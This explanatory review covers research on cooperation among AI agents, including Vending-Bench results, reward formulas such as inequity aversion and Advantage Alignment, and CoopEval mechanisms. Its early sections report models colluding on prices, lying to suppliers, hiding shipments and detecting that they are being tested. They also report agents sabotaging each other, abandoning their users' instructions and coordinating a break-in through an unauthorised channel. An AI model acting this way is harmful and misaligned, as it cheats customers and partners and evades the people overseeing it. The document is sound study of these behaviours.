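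In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A profit goal can therefore produce both the wrong kind of cooperation and too little of it in the same game, as sellers collude against their customers and then break their agreements with each other. Customers gain when a seller breaks a price agreement, as they did when the two shops undercut each other, but if an agent breaks a promise to deliver or pay, whoever trusted it loses.

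### Honest profits and dishonest ones

The newest results suggest that a profit goal does not always lead to misconduct. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. Andon Labs gave Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the same task, so the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained them. However, the two models faced different opponents, and Opus 5.5 played only four games.

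All three of the newer models lied to suppliers. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 had turned against cartels, but it still lied to suppliers. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by roughly 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged the lower amounts. It also refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate shipments.

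Models did not need to lie to succeed. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428, and Opus 5.5 lied and made $9,235. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, which made $11,182. This gap does not show that giving up cartels reduced its earnings, because the scores come from solo games, in which a model has no rivals to collude with.

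A business's financial health may also affect how an AI agent behaves. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run companies in a simulated economy to make money. Many of the companies went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents used to recover their losses, and they often chose harmful methods, such as activity on the dark web. An AI shop assistant that behaves well when the shop is profitable may therefore need monitoring when it is losing money. The researchers repeated their experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models, including two whose safety refusals had been deliberately removed.

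### Agents that recognise the test

All these businesses were simulations, and the agents sometimes knew it. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If such reasoning drove its behavior, the model might treat real customers better. But a model that suspects a test might also behave better than usual because it thinks it is being watched.

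Recognising the test can affect business decisions too. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in November by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper about the benchmark. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. Its suspicions were partly justified, since the published description of the test mentions suppliers that cheat or go out of business. The model placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, negotiated poorly and came twelfth. The rates of lying and collusion in these games are therefore poor forecasts of what agents will do in real shops. The games do show that current models can work out how to fix prices and mislead suppliers without anyone suggesting it.

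Real businesses would give better evidence, but the ones that agents have started are still too small to have a market to divide up. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own companies and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One company, which sells same-day funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

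### Conflict and sacrifice without a profit goal

AI systems do some of this even without a profit goal. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. Only one version could run, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

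Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that a tendency to consider others is separate from capability, because Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. The truce figures fit poorly with that conclusion, since one of the strongest models almost always settled. The lockouts do show that a more capable agent can do more damage before it reconsiders.

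Some of the truces raise a problem, because some agents cooperated by abandoning their users' instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their versions, although their users had not agreed to the contest. The agent working in Rust had looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

Agents have also given up their own tasks for a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines a real break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack, which lasted several days, through an unauthorised message board. METR, an independent research organisation, sent a small team to OpenAI to study it. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one case METR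 documented. An agent doubted whether an experiment was worth the rest of its running time, since it would in effect end the agent's run. It went ahead after the other agents kept urging it on.

Each of these agents had its own cybersecurity task, and none had been asked to help the others or to earn money. They cooperated closely, in a way that harmed Hugging Face. The sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University has suggested three untested explanations for the sacrifice. Training to be agreeable may have made the agent susceptible to pressure from other agents. It may have learned self-sacrifice from the human writing it was trained on. Or developers may have trained it alongside other agents and rewarded them for a shared result, in which case giving up one agent's run can produce the best score.

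## Can a cooperative objective be trained into an AI agent?

The most direct way to train a cooperative agent is to reward it for more than its own gains. Researchers have tried several reward formulas. They can calculate how an agent that followed each formula would play the prisoner's dilemma, but language models trained with these formulas often learn to play differently.

### Giving weight to the other side's payoff

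The simplest formula is the one from the earlier example, an agent's own payoff plus a weight *w* times its partner's. With T again as the payoff of a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator, cooperation scores higher than defection under these conditions:

- against a cooperator, R + *w*R > T + *w*S, which means *w* > (T − R) / (R − S)
- against a defector, S + *w*T > P + *w*P, which means *w* > (P − S) / (T − P)

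The top of each fraction is what the agent gives up by cooperating, and the bottom is what its partner gains. In the standard game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both thresholds are 1/2.

With other payoffs, the two thresholds can differ. Many experiments use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector. An agent with *w* = 1/2 then defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which is roughly the opposite of what a developer would want. So a developer can't choose a safe value of *w* without knowing the payoffs of the deals the agent will make.

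*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how selfish agents can remain while still resolving a social dilemma. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. The game's self-interest level is the largest *s* that resolves the dilemma. With two players, keeping a share *s* is equivalent to setting *w* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. Each player can therefore keep up to two-thirds of its reward in the standard game, and up to three-fifths when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

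Agents in larger groups may have to give away much more of their reward. Suppose seven players can put tokens into a common pot, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before they divide it equally. Each token returns about 0.23 to every player, including the one who contributed it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Now suppose each player keeps a share *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the others. A player who contributes a token bears 0.77*s* of the loss and receives 0.23(1 − *s*) from the others, for a net gain of 0.23 − *s*. A player therefore gains by contributing only if each player gives away more than three-quarters of its reward.

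*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that last for many steps. Sharing all rewards equally always works in theory, because each agent then maximises the total reward, and cooperation raises that total.

### Guilt and envy

Economists have another formula, for people who dislike unequal outcomes. It subtracts a penalty for envy, *e*, when the other player is ahead and a penalty for guilt, *g*, when the agent itself is ahead:

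score = own payoff − *e* × (how far behind) − *g* × (how far ahead)

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while its partner gets 0, so it scores 3 − 3*g*. Cooperating scores 2, so the agent does better by cooperating if *g* is above 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating scores −3*e* and defecting scores 1, so the agent defects. An agent with a high *w*, by contrast, cooperates with both. The drawback of guilt is that two guilt-prone agents can keep defecting against each other.

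Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added these penalties to the rewards of small neural networks, long before anyone trained language models this way. In one game, players had to clean up waste for the group's benefit. In groups of five guilt-prone agents, two consistently did the cleaning and the whole group earned more. Guilt improved cooperation only when enough agents had it, but envy worked even when few did, because envious agents punished defectors. Envy helped most in games where players could overuse a shared resource.

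When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, its benefit disappeared. An agent that pollutes may not be affected by the consequences until much later, when it is hard to learn which action caused them. An immediate penalty makes that action easier to identify.

### What if everyone did the same?

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Economists have turned this into a formula by giving weight *k* to the payoff an agent would get if its partner acted the same way:

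score = (1 − *k*) × (payoff given what the partner does) + *k* × (payoff if the partner did the same)

Against a cooperator in the standard game, cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 3(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 3 − 2*k*. Against a defector, cooperating scores 2*k* and defecting scores 1. Cooperating scores higher in both cases when *k* is above 1/2. The threshold is the same as for *w*, although this agent never counts its partner's payoff.

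In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used this formula to build a "moral" version of GPT-4o with *k* = 0.5, and a "rational" version trained to maximize only its own payoff. They worked out the best strategy for each version in 400 games with different payoffs, then trained GPT-4o to reproduce the reasoning and the answers, without using reinforcement learning. In every training game, one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. Describing the two characters in the instructions had not worked, because GPT-4o cooperated at high rates under both descriptions.

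The table shows how often each player cooperated in six games of this type. The human figures come from an earlier experiment.

| | Moving first | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **Untrained GPT-4o** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Rational version** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Moral version** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

On these averages, the moral version behaved much like untrained GPT-4o. The main difference was that it responded to the stakes. In one game, a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10, while mutual cooperators got 45 each. Players would average 45 if everyone returned cooperation, but 50 if everyone exploited it. Untrained GPT-4o returned cooperation 90 per cent of the time, while the moral version did so 32 per cent of the time, in line with the formula.

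The formula predicted the agents' behaviour less well outside the training game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer was rejected, both players got 10 points. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian agent should propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Their moral version always proposed an equal split and accepted an offer of 15 points only 2 per cent of the time. The rational version never accepted 15 points, even though rejecting the offer earned it only 10. Untrained GPT-4o accepted the same offer 54 per cent of the time, so training made the rational version less likely to take the higher payoff.

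Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices in a market with two sellers. Under instructions that hinted at collusion, untrained GPT-4o charged nearly as much as a monopolist, and the moral version charged the least. Under instructions that stressed competition, the moral version priced well below the competitive level. That was good for customers, but the formula predicts a high price, because a seller that imagines its rival charging the same price should favour one that profits them both. Perhaps the model associated being moral with charging low prices.

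### Rewards for moral conduct

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did use reinforcement learning, on a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared two moral rewards. One enforces a norm against betrayal:

reward = −ξ if the agent defects on a partner that has just cooperated, and 0 otherwise

Here ξ is the size of the penalty. This reward does not penalize the agent for defecting against a defector. The other reward is utilitarian. It adds the two players' payoffs, which is the same as setting *w* = 1.

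Both rewards taught the model to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained agents on four other games with two players and two actions. The agent trained with the norm performed well, but the utilitarian agent kept cooperating even where this made everyone worse off. An agent that had learned to maximise the players' combined payoff would have switched actions in those cases. This one seems to have learned a simpler habit, which produced the highest combined payoff only in the game it trained on. Its reward was a cooperative objective in the strictest sense, but the agent did not pursue that objective in the new games.

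*MoralReason* (2025) argues that these tests are too close to the training game to prove that the agents learned anything general, and criticises an earlier version of the work by Lu and colleagues on similar grounds. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used a harder test. He trained larger models on the prisoner's dilemma, adding a moral reward for their actions to the game's payoffs. He then tested them on 30 short stories with a moral choice, about matters such as corruption, loyalty and whistleblowing, and on 200 questions from ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgement.

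| Model | Unethical conduct in stories, before | After | ETHICS accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.048 | 0.035 | 78.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.050 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.065 | 62.5% | 63.0% |

A lower score in the stories is better. Two models improved slightly and one got worse, and with only 30 stories these differences could easily be chance. Llama improved almost as much, to 0.069, when Singh trained it on selfish payoffs alone. The largest change is the 11.5-point drop in the biggest model's ETHICS accuracy. Singh checked that the model was still answering in the right format, so its judgements had changed. These results show little sign that rewarding cooperation in a simple game makes a model behave better in general.

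### Training on an agent's own earnings

A cooperative reward might be unnecessary if language models kept the cooperative habits they pick up from human writing. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using small open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. They trained the models by reinforcement learning in three two-player games of ten rounds each and rewarded each player only for its own payoffs.

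One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and each knew how much the other valued each item. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they divided ten coins. Each player received a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchanged one message each and then stated how many coins they wanted. If they asked for more than ten in total, they received coins in proportion to their requests.

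The players do best over time if they tell the truth and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets nothing, an average of 50 per player, and their luck evens out over the rounds. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted into defection. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still requested all the coins. Tewolde and colleagues note that earlier work on learning agents had also found that independent learning tends towards defection in one-shot dilemmas. The language models' initial tendency to cooperate did not prevent this.

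Piche and colleagues then rewarded each player for the sum of both payoffs. Pairs of these agents cooperated almost perfectly and averaged 49.9 each. But when they played against greedy agents, which had been rewarded only for their own payoffs, the cooperators got 17.5 and the greedy agents got 50.6. The cooperators would have done better by being greedy too. Any agent that always cooperates has this weakness, whether because of a high *w* or a high *k*.

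Larger models not trained for these games were vulnerable too. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to earn as much as possible against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and accepted the claim.

### An agent that returns favours

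Advantage Alignment is a training method that aims for cooperation without this weakness. Other researchers had developed it for small neural networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much more a player earned after an action than it earned on average in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this credit instead:

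credit in round *t* = Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, so the agent still learns to pursue its own gain. Bₜ is its partner's advantage in the same round. The bracket is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, and γ, a number a little below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. β scales everything after the plus sign.

If the agent has been doing well, the bracket is positive, and actions that help the partner earn extra credit. If it has been doing badly, the bracket is negative, and the same actions lose credit. Suppose a favour costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 3. With the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and with one earlier round in which the agent's advantage was +2, the credit is

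−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.43

so training makes the favour more likely. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was −2, the credit is −3.43, and training makes the favour less likely. The agent learns to return good treatment and to punish bad treatment.

The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
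|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Summed rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gets most of the gains from cooperation and loses little to greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximise its own earnings against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most. A model without Advantage Alignment training that was only told to copy its partner's last move did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not cooperate reliably in the two games about dividing things.

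These agents still maximise their own reward. The formula includes the partner's advantage because the method assumes that the partner tends to choose whatever brings it more reward. If the agent returns good treatment with favours, the partner learns to treat it well, and the agent's own reward rises. This is opponent shaping, the technique from the Bach and Stravinsky example, used here to benefit both sides. It is not a cooperative objective, because it gives no lasting weight to the partner's interests.

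The difference shows when the partner never retaliates. Against the agents trained on summed rewards, Advantage Alignment agents scored 44.9 and their partners scored 37.1. In the game with hats, books and balls, they scored 134 and a partner that always cooperated scored 102.7. A customer who can't easily go elsewhere, or a worker on a dangerous shift, is in much the same position as that partner. Two shops whose agents return favours and punish price cuts could also keep their prices high, though Piche and colleagues did not test this.

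The method is also unreliable. Piche and colleagues ran the training eight times for each game, with different random starting points, and in both of the dividing games two of the eight runs produced a greedy model. These runs lower the average of 41.6 in the table. If the two greedy runs earned about 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, it began to produce garbled output in all three runs. They had not adjusted the settings for Olmo, so better tuning might help.

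The strength of the extra term, β, also has to be set carefully. With β at zero, the agents became greedy in every run. If β is too large, an agent can earn credit by doing badly when its partner also does badly, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

All the games had two players, so an agent that was harmed had only one player to punish. In a market with twenty sellers, withholding a favour from one may hurt the other nineteen, and Piche and colleagues do not test whether their method works in such cases.

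Training also requires the partner's rewards, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. A developer can instead train the agent against copies of itself, because the developer then knows both sides' payoffs, and the agent does not need them once trained. But the payoffs in training may differ from those of a real rival. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents an agent that learns only from its own reward but is meant to resist exploitation and get a partner that would otherwise defect to cooperate.

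### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Piche and colleagues trained models directly on social dilemmas. Developers more commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step before they answer, often on mathematics and code. In 2025, it seemed that this training might make models more selfish.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally within the contributors' group. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The instructions included no goal.

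Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer. Among OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini was a free rider in 69 per cent of cases and o1-preview in 51 per cent. Four models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, never were. The rate for o3-mini was 7 per cent at its low reasoning setting, zero at medium and 30 per cent at high.

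Reasoning models differ from other models in more than their reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes closer because it tests a single model, GPT-4o, in a one-round public goods game with groups of four. Cooperation fell by about 60 per cent when the model had to work through five or six reasoning steps, and did not recover with more steps. Working through the options will show that contributing nothing earns a player the most, and a model without a cooperative goal may then act on that.

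Newer models fit this pattern less well. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than reasoning ability, size or generation did. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's small models became far less cooperative. OpenAI's rate was back up to 48.4 per cent for the larger GPT-5.4.

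Some of that cooperation depends on there being another round to come. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten, but never in the last round, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) also found that last-round behaviour varied between reasoning models, from continued cooperation to systematic defection. The researchers compared Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with older models that did not reason at length. The newer models relied more on how their partner was playing and on its reputation. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the best choice, the newer models cooperated almost every time, unlike the older ones. This evidence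 suggests that reasoning makes models better at identifying which choice has the highest payoff, and that how they act on this depends on the rest of their training.

Some models withhold information even when they would lose nothing by sharing it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting in a shared task with this condition. The less cooperative models understood the task but treated information as something to bargain with. The notes may be rationalisations rather than explanations of the models' choices, though the same pattern appeared across many runs.

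Models also often cooperate when they gain nothing by it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a combined 120. If the players fell short, there was a chance, which the researchers varied, that they would lose all the units they had kept. Four of five commercial models contributed even when that chance was zero, which wasted every unit they gave. Several could correctly say which choice would earn more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

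When the instructions said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most of the models gave less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted players that never contributed. Every model still contributed something, even though the target was impossible to reach. In mixed groups of models where the other agents paid exactly their fair share, one agent that stopped paying in the last round was often enough to make the group miss the target.

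## Can rules between agents make cooperation pay?

An agent trained on the sum of both sides' payoffs loses badly to a greedy one. Many game theorists would therefore leave the agent selfish and change the rules so that it earns more by cooperating than by defecting. This makes cooperation profitable without putting it before profit. The agent still pursues only its own earnings, so it will defect as soon as the rules stop making cooperation worthwhile.

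The examples below use the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

### Repetition

Suppose that after each round, A and B play again with probability δ. B follows a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until A defects and then defecting for ever. If A always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round. If A defects now, it gets 3 once and then 1 in each later round, because its best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well.

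A therefore gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ), so A does at least as well by cooperating when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2

With other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is also 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is milder because it only copies the partner's last move, and in the standard game it deters a selfish agent at the same threshold.

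The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both defect. Retaliation is then no longer a threat in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Language models don't always defect from the start, however. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating only in the last round.

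### Reputation

Two agents that will never meet again can't retaliate against each other, but their later partners can. In a reputation system, agents change partners every round and can look up each new partner's record. Under one rule that works, every agent starts in good standing and permanently loses it by defecting on a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate only with partners in good standing. A defector gains 1, but all its later partners defect on it, so the threshold is again 1/2, as long as every future partner sees what it did.

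To apply this rule, an agent needs the records of its partner's earlier partners as well as its partner's own record. The rule requires defecting against a known cheat and forbids defecting against an honest partner, but both look the same in a list of the partner's past moves.

### Contracts and mediators

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount *c*. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *c* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *c* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when *c* is more than 1. With a payment of 2, the game becomes:

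| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so it doesn't need to trust B or guess B's intentions. The contract only moves payoffs from one player to the other, so the total in each cell is the same as before. If both cooperate, the contract moves nothing.

A mediator is a third party that follows a public plan to choose an agent's action if the agent asks it to. In a prisoner's dilemma between A and B, a useful mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player that delegates alone. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself, because the mediator then defects for B. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, as a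 selfish A would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than defecting, and it is better when B also delegates.

### Six models and four mechanisms

All of this assumes that agents work out their interests correctly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models do. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points.

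The models played four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and another was a public goods game with three players and a pot that grew by half. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to hand over more money while a business owner decided whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by charging just less than the other, until both charge 2.

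Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds. That is enough to deter a rational player from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, because it gains 1 by defecting but loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over three rounds of retaliation. Under the other two mechanisms, the models designed the rules themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approvals went forward. A contract took effect only if every player signed it. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

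The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The paper reports the averages in the last column on this scale. The other columns show its results for each game, converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
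| **Reputation, detailed records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Reputation, simple records** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

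Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over repetition comes from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Mediators did about as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition beat both contracts and mediators in the trust game. With only three runs of each combination, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Reputation did worse than everything else by a much larger margin.

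Reputation failed partly because the models did not reward good records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. When the partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Detailed records, which in theory make the system work, produced less cooperation than simple ones. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly, and shorter histories did tend to help. A few defectors can also do more damage when partners keep changing, because everyone who retaliates against them gets a worse record.

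The models' reasoning fits the idea that they cooperated for profit. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, sorted the reasons the models gave for their decisions. Under the mechanisms, the most common reasons were maximising their own payoff and finding the best reply to what a rational opponent would do. The models almost never mentioned a dislike of unequal outcomes.

### When better-scoring models spread

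Businesses tend to replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of the six models and letting the ones with higher payoffs take a larger share of the population over 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, the pressure to earn more removed what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o died out because the other models exploited it, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mechanism, the same pressure raised the average to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediators and contracts. (The method does not work for reputation, where partners change.) Models that defected when cooperation was more profitable, or that failed to delegate to a good mediator, earned less and became less common.

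This is the study's most encouraging result, because it means that competition for profit need not erode cooperation. It also makes repetition look better than its average of 0.59 suggests, and repetition needs no contract or third party. But the simulation only changed the mix of six ready-made models, none of which could learn new ways to get around the rules. Further training might teach models to exploit gaps in a contract, just as it taught Piche and colleagues' small model to lie about its coins. Tewolde and colleagues have not yet tested agents built to exploit such gaps.

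### Why mutual defection can survive

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has an equilibrium and some other outcome would be better for every player, then each mechanism has an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of that better outcome. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also needs the detailed records.

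The equilibrium is subgame perfect, a demanding standard under which no player can gain by changing its plan at any point, even after someone has broken the agreement. In the proof, the players aim for the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. This threat is credible because no player can gain by leaving the old equilibrium on its own.

For the same reason, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Suppose B plans to reject every contract and always defect. A can't bring a contract into force alone, and cooperating would get it 0 instead of 1, so A defects too. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan. Repetition, reputation and mediation also each have an equilibrium in which everyone always defects. The theorem proves that cooperation is possible under these rules, but the players still have to select it. Trivedi and colleagues treat this selection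 problem as central to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the contracts the language models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the public goods game, the figure was 94 per cent. A group needs only one good proposal, and in most of the games at least one won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

### Promises that backfire

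The contracts in *CoopEval* bind nobody until everyone has signed. A simpler arrangement would let each agent promise to pay the other for cooperating, and a court would enforce the promise. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that such side payments often don't lead to efficient outcomes, even if contracts cost nothing to write, everyone knows everyone else's payoffs and the court enforces every promise. Many economists have believed that they do, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase's work in 1960.

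In one example, two people can each spend 5 to provide a unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. A promise from each to pay the other slightly more than 2 for contributing would be enough to make both contribute.

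But A can do better by contributing nothing and promising B slightly more than 1 for contributing, which covers B's loss. A then gets almost 3, B gets almost nothing, and the total is 3 instead of 4. (If B has already promised A a reward for contributing, A can cancel its own incentive to contribute by promising B a still larger sum if both contribute.) B could do the same to A, so the pair of promises that would benefit both doesn't last.

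This plan is profitable only if T − (P − S), the amount a lone defector keeps after buying its partner's cooperation, is more than R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector keeps 4, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. In the standard game it keeps 2, the same as from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's result as ruling out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the version they use, promises by each side to pay exactly 1 would just about sustain it.

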